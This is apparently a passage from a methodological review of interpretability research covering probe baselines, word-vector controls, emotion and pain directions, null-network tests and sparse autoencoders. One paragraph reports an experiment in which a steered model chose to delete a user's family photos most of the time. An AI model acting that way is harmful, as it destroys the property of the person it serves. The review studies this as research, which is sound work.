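Baselines also vary with how researchers train them. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe on an untrained network was right for no more than 37% of squares, whereas Li and colleagues' figures imply about 73% for a very similar comparison. A probe that always answered "empty" would beat 37%, so that baseline was too weak to be informative. The conclusion still holds because the probe's score on the trained network, 99.6%, is far above both figures, but a score of 80% would have looked impressive only against the 37% baseline.

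### Seven language models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of the answers were illegal.

Yuan and Søgaard wanted to avoid the weaknesses of probes, so they compared the models with each other. They learned a linear map from one model's activity to another's and measured the cosine similarity between the two after mapping, which ranged from 69% to 97% (100% is a perfect match). They concluded that the models had learned similar features of the board, and that this was stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes had given.

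The legal-move results show that many architectures can learn the task. The original probes and their interventions are better evidence that the models represent the board than the similarity scores are. The models compared had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so the models did not share an accurate representation of the board. Two models that receive the same moves can also have similar activity because both retain information about those moves, and the comparison includes no untrained pair to measure how much similarity this produces.

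### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg set out to give probe scores a common scale. The researcher first declares some simple information about the input, O, from which a readout could predict the quantity without the computation of interest. The full input is I. For a quantity T measured with R²,

floor = 1 − (average variance of T given O) / (total variance of T)

ceiling = 1 − (average variance of T given I) / (total variance of T)

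headroom = ceiling − floor

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. It is 0 when the probe only matches the score from the simple information, 1 when it extracts everything the input allows, and negative when it scores below the floor set by the simple information.

For the carpet network, the weighted sum of width and length scores 0.99 when rooms measure 3 to 5 metres on each side and 0.91 when they measure 1 to 7 metres. These scores are the floors, and the ceiling is 1. A probe score of 0.97 therefore gives U = (0.97 − 0.99)/0.01 = −2 for the narrower range and U = (0.97 − 0.91)/0.09 ≈ 0.67 for the wider one.

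For Othello, Garg used accuracy in place of R². The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg computed three floors from increasingly detailed summaries of the moves, none of which included any flips:

- The first summary contains only the square's position and the number of moves so far.
- The next adds whether one of the last four moves was on that square, who made it, and how far the square is from the latest move.
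- The richest adds whether anyone has played on the square, who did, and how long ago. This is the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

Garg then trained new probes on the network that Li and colleagues had released:

| Simple information | Floor, black/white | U, nonlinear probe (0.89) | U, linear probe (0.74) | Floor, mine/theirs | U, linear probe (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
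| Position | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Recent moves | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Disc placement | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

For the nonlinear black/white probe and the richest floor, the calculation is (0.89 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.45. Garg used unrounded scores, so some entries differ slightly from what the rounded scores give. For example, the last entry is 0.92, but the rounded scores would give 0.95.

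The linear black/white probe is less accurate than a baseline that uses who placed each disc and ignores every flip, so its accuracy of 0.74 is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear mine/theirs probe closes nearly all of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so the network must have computed most of the flips and stored the result in a form that a weighted sum can read.

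There is more reason to be cautious about the nonlinear probe's 0.45, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes the values as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was right 98.3% of the time. That would give a U of more than 0.9 against a floor of 0.80, although their random split may have raised the score slightly. Much of the gap between 0.45 and 0.9 probably comes from the amount of data used to train the probe, not from what the network represents.

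The −0.30 is also exaggerated, because Garg estimated each floor with the best of several readouts, mostly nonlinear, and then compared it with a linear probe. When Garg used linear readouts throughout, the black/white floor fell to 0.76 and U rose to −0.07. Conditional probing led to the same conclusion. Adding the network's activity to the placement information lowered the accuracy of a linear black/white readout by 0.001 and raised that of a mine/theirs readout by 0.18.

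### Choosing the floor

If position is the baseline, the linear black/white probe achieves a third of the possible improvement over it, and a researcher could report that the network partly represents the absolute colours in linear form. That finding disappears if disc placement is the baseline instead. The network, probe and score are the same in both cases, so the choice of baseline is a researcher degree of freedom.

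The floor has to match the claim. If the claim is that the network tracks flips, the floor should include everything about the moves except flips. A summary that also guessed at flips with a few rules of thumb would raise the floor, and one that simulated the whole game would raise it to 1 and leave no headroom. Garg recommends declaring the quantity, the simple information and the full input before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a nested series of floors when there is no single obvious choice. Across the series in the Othello table, the mine/theirs result barely depends on the floor, while the black/white result depends on it heavily. It is harder to decide what counts as simple information in language, where even the spelling of a name can reveal part of the answer.

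The ceiling also matters, especially when researchers compare scores across datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. To weight the studies properly, the network has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. A probe for the total weight had an R² of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data with noisier studies, which contain less information about this variation. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U therefore stayed about the same, at 0.78 on the familiar data and 0.82 on the noisier data. The conditional gain, measured with linear probes, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. It would have suggested that the representation had deteriorated, because it has no ceiling to correct for the poorer data.

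Outside such controlled settings, researchers usually have to estimate both the floor and the ceiling, and underestimating either makes U too high. When the headroom is only a few hundredths, a small difference in the score produces a large change in U, so the raw scores are easier to interpret.

### When a linear probe succeeds too easily

Kutluozen and colleagues question whether a successful linear probe shows that a network represents a quantity linearly. They start from a known result about random features. If a layer has enough random nonlinear units, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth function of the input. A linear probe can then find that sum even if the network has learned nothing.

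They demonstrated this with a simulation in which they used fixed random waves to turn two hidden numbers into 256 inputs, then fed these to a small network. About 100 untrained units were enough for a linear probe to recover the two numbers almost perfectly.

They reversed the probe, predicting the network's activity from the quantities, to distinguish this case from a network organised around the numbers. The R² is the share of the activity's variation that the quantities explain linearly. For networks with 1,024 units, it was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained to report the two numbers, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. The ordinary probe score was close to 1 for all three.

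They also tested whether the quantities account for the directions in which the activity varies most, and whether a probe trained in one setting works in another, such as a different drawing style.

Pretrained vision networks fell between the extremes. For DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, the positions of people and animals explained 18% of the variation in activity, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained network's share was about a third of the maximum possible for a linear code for those positions. When the researchers trained probes on one style and tested them on the other, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The trained network still scored higher on the new style, so training had added something that carried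 over between styles.

Decoding sometimes improved while the decoded quantities explained a smaller share of the network's activity. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, the ordinary probe score rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of activity explained by the positions fell from 0.257 to 0.169. On two standard image collections, probes decoded the quantities better from the trained network than from an untrained copy, but the quantities explained less of the trained network's activity.

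These results are evidence against the strong claim that networks organise their inputs mainly along the probed quantities, but they do not show that the networks failed to learn the positions. As Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge, a network that serves many purposes has to encode much besides the quantities one researcher picked. A quantity that accounts for a small share of the activity can also still control the output. Kutluozen and colleagues tested only vision networks, and the random-features argument probably applies only weakly to Othello-GPT, because the board depends on long chains of flips and even a nonlinear probe could not recover it from an untrained network of the same width.

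### What a probe can show about use

A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks the information the probe was trained to find, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT illustrate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar case in language, where nonlinear probes recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones.

Othello networks, like the Pythia models described earlier, can carry information that they don't seem to use. Hazineh and colleagues changed the encoded board at one layer at a time and checked whether the network's move predictions changed to match. The changes worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although linear probes read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. The network had probably already used the board to choose its moves by then, leaving only a copy behind. In single-layer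 networks, a linear probe could again read much of the board and the interventions again failed, yet even the smallest of these networks chose legal moves about 95% of the time. The interventions did work in a four-layer network.

"Use" can also mean, more broadly, relying on a representation to learn new tasks. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks did not rely on the full board in this way, but the networks could still rely on it to choose the next move.

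The network may have ways to find legal moves without using the board, even if intervening on the encoded board changes its moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the network's preferred moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first, increasingly so towards the end. The network could not have derived those moves from a complete board that it had not yet computed. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But when they changed the encoded board in these late positions, the moves still changed to match, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the change. They suggested that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that it makes a quick guess in early layers and corrects it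 later using the board.

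## Check what words alone reveal about places, dates and emotions

For Othello, Garg could list what the moves reveal without working out which discs flip. In language, no clear boundary separates what the words reveal from what a model must work out. The spelling of "Kraków" hints at Poland, and a model trained on many sentences about Kraków has processed the name alongside Polish towns, rulers and dishes. A probe that finds the city's latitude may be reading a map inside the model, or only traces of the words that appeared near the name.

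### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran long lists of names through Llama-2, a family of language models. They recorded the activity at the last token of each name (a token is a word or part of one) and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude, or for a date. These are the R² scores on names kept out of the probes' training:

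| Names | Number | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, and scores rose through the first half of the layers. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned linear representations of space and time, which they called basic ingredients of a world model.

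They also raised the main objection themselves. Suppose a network stores only which country each place is in, with a separate yes-or-no feature for every country. A linear probe can then calculate

predicted latitude = sum over all countries of (country's average latitude × membership)

where membership is 1 for the place's own country and 0 for the rest. This puts every place at the centre of its country. The geography is then in the probe's weights, which come from the labels, and the network needs no information about which countries are neighbours.

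To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, but leaving out a century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, because broader yes-or-no features, such as being in Scandinavia, could produce the same result.

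### One fixed vector per word

A static word embedding gives every word a single list of numbers, called its vector, learned from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", because the embedding doesn't take the rest of the sentence into account. Researchers represent a longer name or a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

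Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors as a baseline for published probing results. This baseline tests whether a probe's success requires anything beyond looking up which words usually appear near those in a name. It can't test whether the geographic information came from training, because static vectors also contain knowledge learned from text. It also underestimates what word associations can provide, since a model that learned from more text and kept track of context could store far richer ones.

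Barenholtz used the same place and person names, training and test split, and type of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark, but replaced the network's activity with averaged word vectors. These vectors predicted place coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the embedding. The published Llama-2 scores were 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death.

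Some of the clues are easy to recognise. Names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west had vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Names of places further south were closer to "dengue". Similarity to some words like these correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, though none of them are coordinates.

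### Sorting by country and ordering within it

The gap between 0.59 and 0.88 looks large, so Barenholtz examined what the extra accuracy consisted of. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of about 0.96. A predictor given only the century of a person's death scores 1.00 after rounding. Both beat Llama-2. When Barenholtz replaced each of the 7-billion-weight model's predictions with its average prediction for that place's country, discarding all detail within countries, the score for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

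Within countries, the transformer's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe embeddings. Within centuries, no representation's predictions correlated with year of death above 0.12. The transformer's advantage therefore came mostly from assigning names to the right country or century, which richer word associations would also improve.

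Another of Barenholtz's results suggests that this understates what Llama-2 contains. Almost all the variation in coordinates lies between countries, so learning local geography does little to reduce a probe's total error. Barenholtz removed everything in the activity that a place's country could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. Its predictions correlated with position within countries at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After Barenholtz also removed what static vectors could predict beyond country membership, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Much of the local ordering therefore could not be linearly recovered from the static vectors, although the paper gives no comparable score for a probe trained on static vectors with country removed.

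Barenholtz also held out whole continents and whole periods. When a continent was missing from the probe's training, R² was negative for every representation, which is worse than guessing the average location. This test is harsh, because a network could store an accurate globe in its own coordinates and still fail. With the Americas missing, the probe has almost no examples from far west of Greenwich, and longitude is not a linear function of position on a globe.

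The transformers differed more clearly from the static vectors when the probe was tested on periods left out of its training. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for the smaller Pythia-2.8B, but negative for all the static vectors. When the training data included nobody who died between 1600 and 1814, the probe's median error for that period was 97 years with Llama-2 and 183 with GloVe. These scores are modest, but they are the best sign in the comparison that the transformers do more than sort names into groups they have seen.

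### Vectors for identified places and people

Averaged words can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, an embedding that gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with. The comparison covers only the places and people that have such a vector:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
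|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, identified article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Barenholtz concluded that the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on year of death. The match on coordinates depends on the metric. The article vectors and Pythia have similar R², which gives most weight to the largest errors, but Pythia's typical error is half that of the article vectors.

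The article vectors also have an unfair advantage because each one already represents the correct place or person, which a transformer has to infer from the name. Like the place names, they come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations can support most of the decoding once a name has been matched to the right place or person.

### Spelling and wording

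A baseline can do well without using the meaning of words. Garg predicted coordinates from the sequences of two to four characters in each place name. The R² was 0.61 for places worldwide, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York City. The worldwide score is slightly higher than the one from averaged word vectors, partly because Garg's readouts were more flexible. It also helped that about a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark had moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

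For the world and the United States, the Llama-2 probes achieved 63% to 77% of the possible improvement over these floors. For New York City, the published scores of 0.22 and 0.36 fell below the floor or within its margin of error. Gurnee and Tegmark took the larger model's improvement on New York as a hint that big enough models could form detailed maps of cities. But many New York names contain a borough or a number, and a model that used those clues slightly better would show the same improvement.

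Garg applied the same check to probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained to tell true statements from false ones. A text baseline that used only letter and word sequences scored near chance on most of their datasets, but its accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99 on number comparisons. A probe's accuracy when trained and tested on those comparisons is therefore weak evidence that it detects more than wording. Transfer between datasets gave better evidence. When trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about what Spanish words mean, the baseline had an accuracy of 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97, a result that shared wording cannot explain. However, the baseline has no information about which Spanish and English words usually go together, so the comparison leaves open whether the probes detect truth or how familiar a statement is.

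Probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social class did much worse against a text-only baseline. Chen and colleagues had reported accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 from the activity of a Llama-2 chat model. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98, and every probe's accuracy fell within the text classifier's margin of error. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. Finding one would require conversations with few enough clues that a probe could outperform the text classifier.

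### Emotions without emotion words

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They tried to exclude the simplest lexical explanation by forbidding the emotion word and its direct synonyms in the prompt. To get each "emotion vector", the researchers averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over the other emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activity varies on neutral text.

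Banning an emotion's name from a story still leaves the words that usually surround it. Barenholtz points to a story written for "desperate", about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. A reader can guess the emotion from "arrest" and "job". The original stories are unavailable, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated from the same prompt with a different model. Using averaged word vectors, Barenholtz identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with about 8% for random guessing. With only the static vector of each emotion's name and no training stories, accuracy was still 28% to 33%.

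Human writing gave a similar result. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, Barenholtz deleted every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, about a quarter of the total. The average AUC fell by only about 0.01, from around 0.80. (AUC is the probability that a random example of the category scores higher than a random example of something else, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

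Sofroniew and colleagues had expected a simple embedding to recover a similar arrangement of emotions, and they base their case more on other tests. In one, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and feeling great. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two messages, which differ by one digit, but in late layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. In another, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion looked similar in early layers but different in later ones. Averaged word vectors can barely capture either difference, as Barenholtz accepts, so these results are much better evidence of processing in context than the decoding of stories is.

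### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a single direction that separates pain from related states in 25 language models. They wrote 200 short first-person sentences, half about physical or psychological pain and half controls about topics such as fear, anger and neutral events. The direction is the average activity for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls. On held-out sentences it gave an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. Barenholtz applied the same method to averaged word vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. For pain versus intense pleasure, the word vectors' AUC fell to 0.66 to 0.71, whereas every language model separated the two.

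Whether the direction is specific to pain depends heavily on what the researchers subtract. The controls included fear and anger, so subtracting the controls' average makes the pain direction less similar to both. With this method, its cosine similarity was 0.12 with the fear direction and 0.21 with the negative emotion direction (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). When Tagliabue and colleagues built all the directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static vectors. In GloVe, the similarity between the pain and fear directions rose from 0.05 to 0.61.

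In the third version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran the static baseline themselves and confirmed that it separates the sentences, but they argued that the baseline misses other properties of the direction. In the language models, conversations in which a user mistreats the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than conversations about the user's own suffering. In four static embeddings, the gap ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

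They then rewrote the insults so that users insulted themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The score fell in at least 22 of the 25 models, so the target of the insult matters. But about half of the rise above neutral conversations remained, and the wording may account for it. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may also follow the pain of whoever speaks next rather than the model's own.

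### Interventions

Static vectors cannot explain what happens when researchers change a network's activity. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. Holding it at different values changed the predicted decade in all three of their examples. They also silenced a neuron linked to location. In five of the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most, the next word was "Europe". The model evidently uses this neuron, but the result is as consistent with a feature for a region as with a coordinate.

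An intervention can also change a model's answer just by making a word more likely. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found a direction in its activity for each spatial relation. They then added one of these directions and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added relation in all 100 trials each for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5 of 100 for "behind". A trial counted as a success if the answer contained the right word, so a direction that only made the word "above" more likely would pass. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the encoded position of a taxi in Manhattan, the network had to choose a turn that depended on the street layout, which is much harder to explain by word likelihood alone.

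Tehenan and colleagues also report that the relations combine like directions in space, but this result depends on the readout. In the full activity, the sum of "above" and "right" had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 with "diagonally above and right". After the researchers reduced the activity to a few principal components, the similarity was 0.99.

For emotions, the interventions are more specific. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated strongly with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences beforehand (r = 0.85).

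Adding the pain direction also changes a model's behaviour. Tagliabue and colleagues offered a fine-tuned model two buttons, one that deletes the user's family photos and one that turns on a lamp. With the pain direction added, the model chose deletion 83% of the time, compared with 10% for a sadness direction, 8% for random directions and 0% without steering. But it pressed a free button for relieving pain less often with the pain direction added (56%) than without steering (86%). When the researchers asked the steered model which of two buttons was better and which was worse, it named the harmful button in both answers on 52% of prompts. Without any added direction, the model never chose to delete the photos in 140 conversations where users mistreated it. The pain direction can disrupt the model's choices when researchers add it at the right strength, but these results don't show that it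 works like pain or that it drives such choices in ordinary use.

### Whether word associations count as a representation

Some researchers would reject the contrast between word statistics and knowledge of the world. People mention neighbouring places together because the places are near each other, so a compressed record of which places are mentioned together is also a rough record of geography. Under the permissive definition of a representation, averaged word vectors already represent latitude.

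Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, describe similar findings as further evidence of grounded representations. They took the vectors that commercial embedding models return for whole texts, subtracted those of early texts from those of late ones, and used the difference to order other texts. This recovered meaningful chronological order in American presidents' annual addresses from 1988 to 2019. As a control, they planned to build the time axis from randomly chosen, unordered texts, which should give correlations near zero. That control can rule out noise, but not the possibility that the order comes from the names of each decade's wars and politicians.

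Barenholtz claims only that decoding accuracy cannot distinguish a world model from stored associations, not that language models lack world models. One proposed remedy is to test items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names suggest. For example, a researcher could tell a model that a fictional town called Port Wellington lies on the north coast of Norway, probe for its latitude, and then change the encoded latitude to see whether the model's answer about daylight at midsummer changes. The words that usually appear near "Port" and "Wellington" would suggest a town on the other side of the world.

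## Run the same analysis on networks that learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests. At the 5% level, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

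*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar test on a language model. The researchers replaced the trained weights of BERT, an early transformer, with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the randomized network and averaged the activity over each sentence. Some directions in this activity correlated with whether the review was positive or negative (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

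A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the individual correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it may well be real. A random BERT still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence retains information about its words, though in scrambled form. The probe can then learn from labelled examples that the vector for "awful" indicates a negative review. BERT's training didn't contribute to this result, since the review supplied the words and the labels connected them with sentiment.

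Other methods have the same problem. Maps of the pixels that supposedly drive an image classifier's decision can still look plausible after researchers randomise the classifier's weights. Researchers have also found circuits in random networks, and untrained networks can predict some recorded brain activity.

### Comparing one score with many null networks

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a statistical test. The researcher chooses a statistic, such as probe accuracy, and builds B null networks that lack the mechanism in question. The researcher then runs the whole analysis on each of them, including the training of a new probe, and calculates

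p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of p keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of null networks, B. The choice of B only limits how small p can get. The smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 null networks and about 0.0099 with 100.

In the carpet example, a probe on the trained network explained 97% of the variation in area, and a probe on an untrained network explained 93%. A single untrained network doesn't show how much such scores vary. If the researcher trains probes on 100 untrained networks and none reaches 97%, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four of them do, p is 5/101, or about 0.05, and the evidence that the trained network learned to represent area is much weaker.

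The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. The trained network's lead grew in later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a significant difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is available from the identity of each word and survives a pass through random layers.

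The third task used the place names from Gurnee and Tegmark's study and a small Pythia model. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45 for coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The last layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null networks, but the null networks hardly differed from one another, so even a modest gain would be many standard deviations. A report should therefore give the difference in score along with the p-value.

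### What each kind of null network can rule out

Null networks differ in how much of the original they preserve:

| Null | What it preserves | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh starting weights | The architecture and the inputs | Would any network of this design give the result? |
| Re-drawn weights of matched size | Also the typical size of the weights in each part of the trained network | Does the result depend only on how large the weights became? |
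| Trained embeddings, random later layers | What the model stores about each word by itself | Did the later layers add anything? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network's activity | Could the readout fit arbitrary labels equally well? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that step | Did the result need the rest of training? |
| Training on another task | The effects of training in general | Did this particular task matter? |

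Training changes the size of the weights, and with it the size of the activity in later layers. The matched-size version controls for this change, which alone could make a trained network differ from a fresh one. A partly trained checkpoint needs more care as a baseline because it may already contain the representation. In Xun's study of Pythia models, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly at step 1,000, so using that checkpoint as the baseline would have made the variable look unlearned.

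*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activity at random. This scrambles what individual units do but leaves all distances between states unchanged, so it suits claims about single units, such as a neuron that follows release dates. This null would be useless for probing, because a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights scores the same before and after a rotation.

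The extra computation is rarely a good reason to leave out null networks. Researchers can rotate activity or shuffle labels without retraining the network, and if they re-draw the weights of a single layer, they only need to run the inputs through the network again.

### How sparse autoencoders work

A probe can find only features the researcher chose to label, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce a list of candidate features without needing labels. Researchers developed SAEs for language models because a single unit in these models often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Each feature would then be a direction in the network's activity, and only a few would be present at a time.

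An SAE is a small network that rebuilds another network's activity from a few active latents. If x is the activity for one token, the SAE calculates

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z lists the activity of every latent and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function f sets negative values to zero, and in the TopK design it also keeps only the k largest values. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Designs without a fixed limit on the number of active latents add a penalty on their total activity. A latent's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction.

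Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* how Anthropic used this method to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, then manipulated that direction to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into all its answers.

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to read through. Researchers therefore use automated interpretability scoring:

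1. They collect the passages in which a latent is most active.
2. A language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "references to time and deadlines".
3. A language model receives the description and a mixture of other passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent.

The score measures how often the predictions are right. In a variant called fuzzing, certain words in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether those are the words that activate the latent.

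### SAEs on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared four variants of each model and a control:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before the first training step
- a model with all its weights re-drawn at random, matched in mean and variance to the trained ones
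- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- as a control, the trained model with a new random vector in place of a word's embedding every time the word occurs

They scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random variants overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activity of the random and trained variants similarly well, and the random variants with matched weights were closer to the trained model on this measure than the model from before training was. In the smallest model, the random variants scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

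Some latents show how a random network can do so well. One, from a model with trained embeddings and random later layers, responded to the word "small". Its automatic description was "Adjectives describing size", plus some vaguer possibilities. Another, from a fully random model, responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. Its description was about people or entities with authority over something. It is easy to predict when a latent that responds to a single word will activate, and the description can make the latent sound as if it represents a concept.

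Heap and colleagues therefore measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. They added up a latent's activity on each token, converted the totals to shares pᵢ and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but mostly stayed low in the random ones, so their latents still responded to only one or a few tokens even in late layers.

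High entropy alone does not distinguish a trained network from the control, because the control had it too. The control's latents responded to many different tokens, with no pattern that a description could capture. In the largest model, only the trained variant had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. An average interpretability score does not separate these latents from those that respond to a single word. Reporting each latent's score together with its entropy would separate them, with almost no extra work.

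Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score can't support the claim that the features are learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They studied one family of models and repeated the measurements with several seeds only for the smallest model.

### Random dictionaries on a trained model

An SAE can also find the wrong features in a network that did learn something. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and created each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once.

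When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct most of the data while missing the great majority of features.

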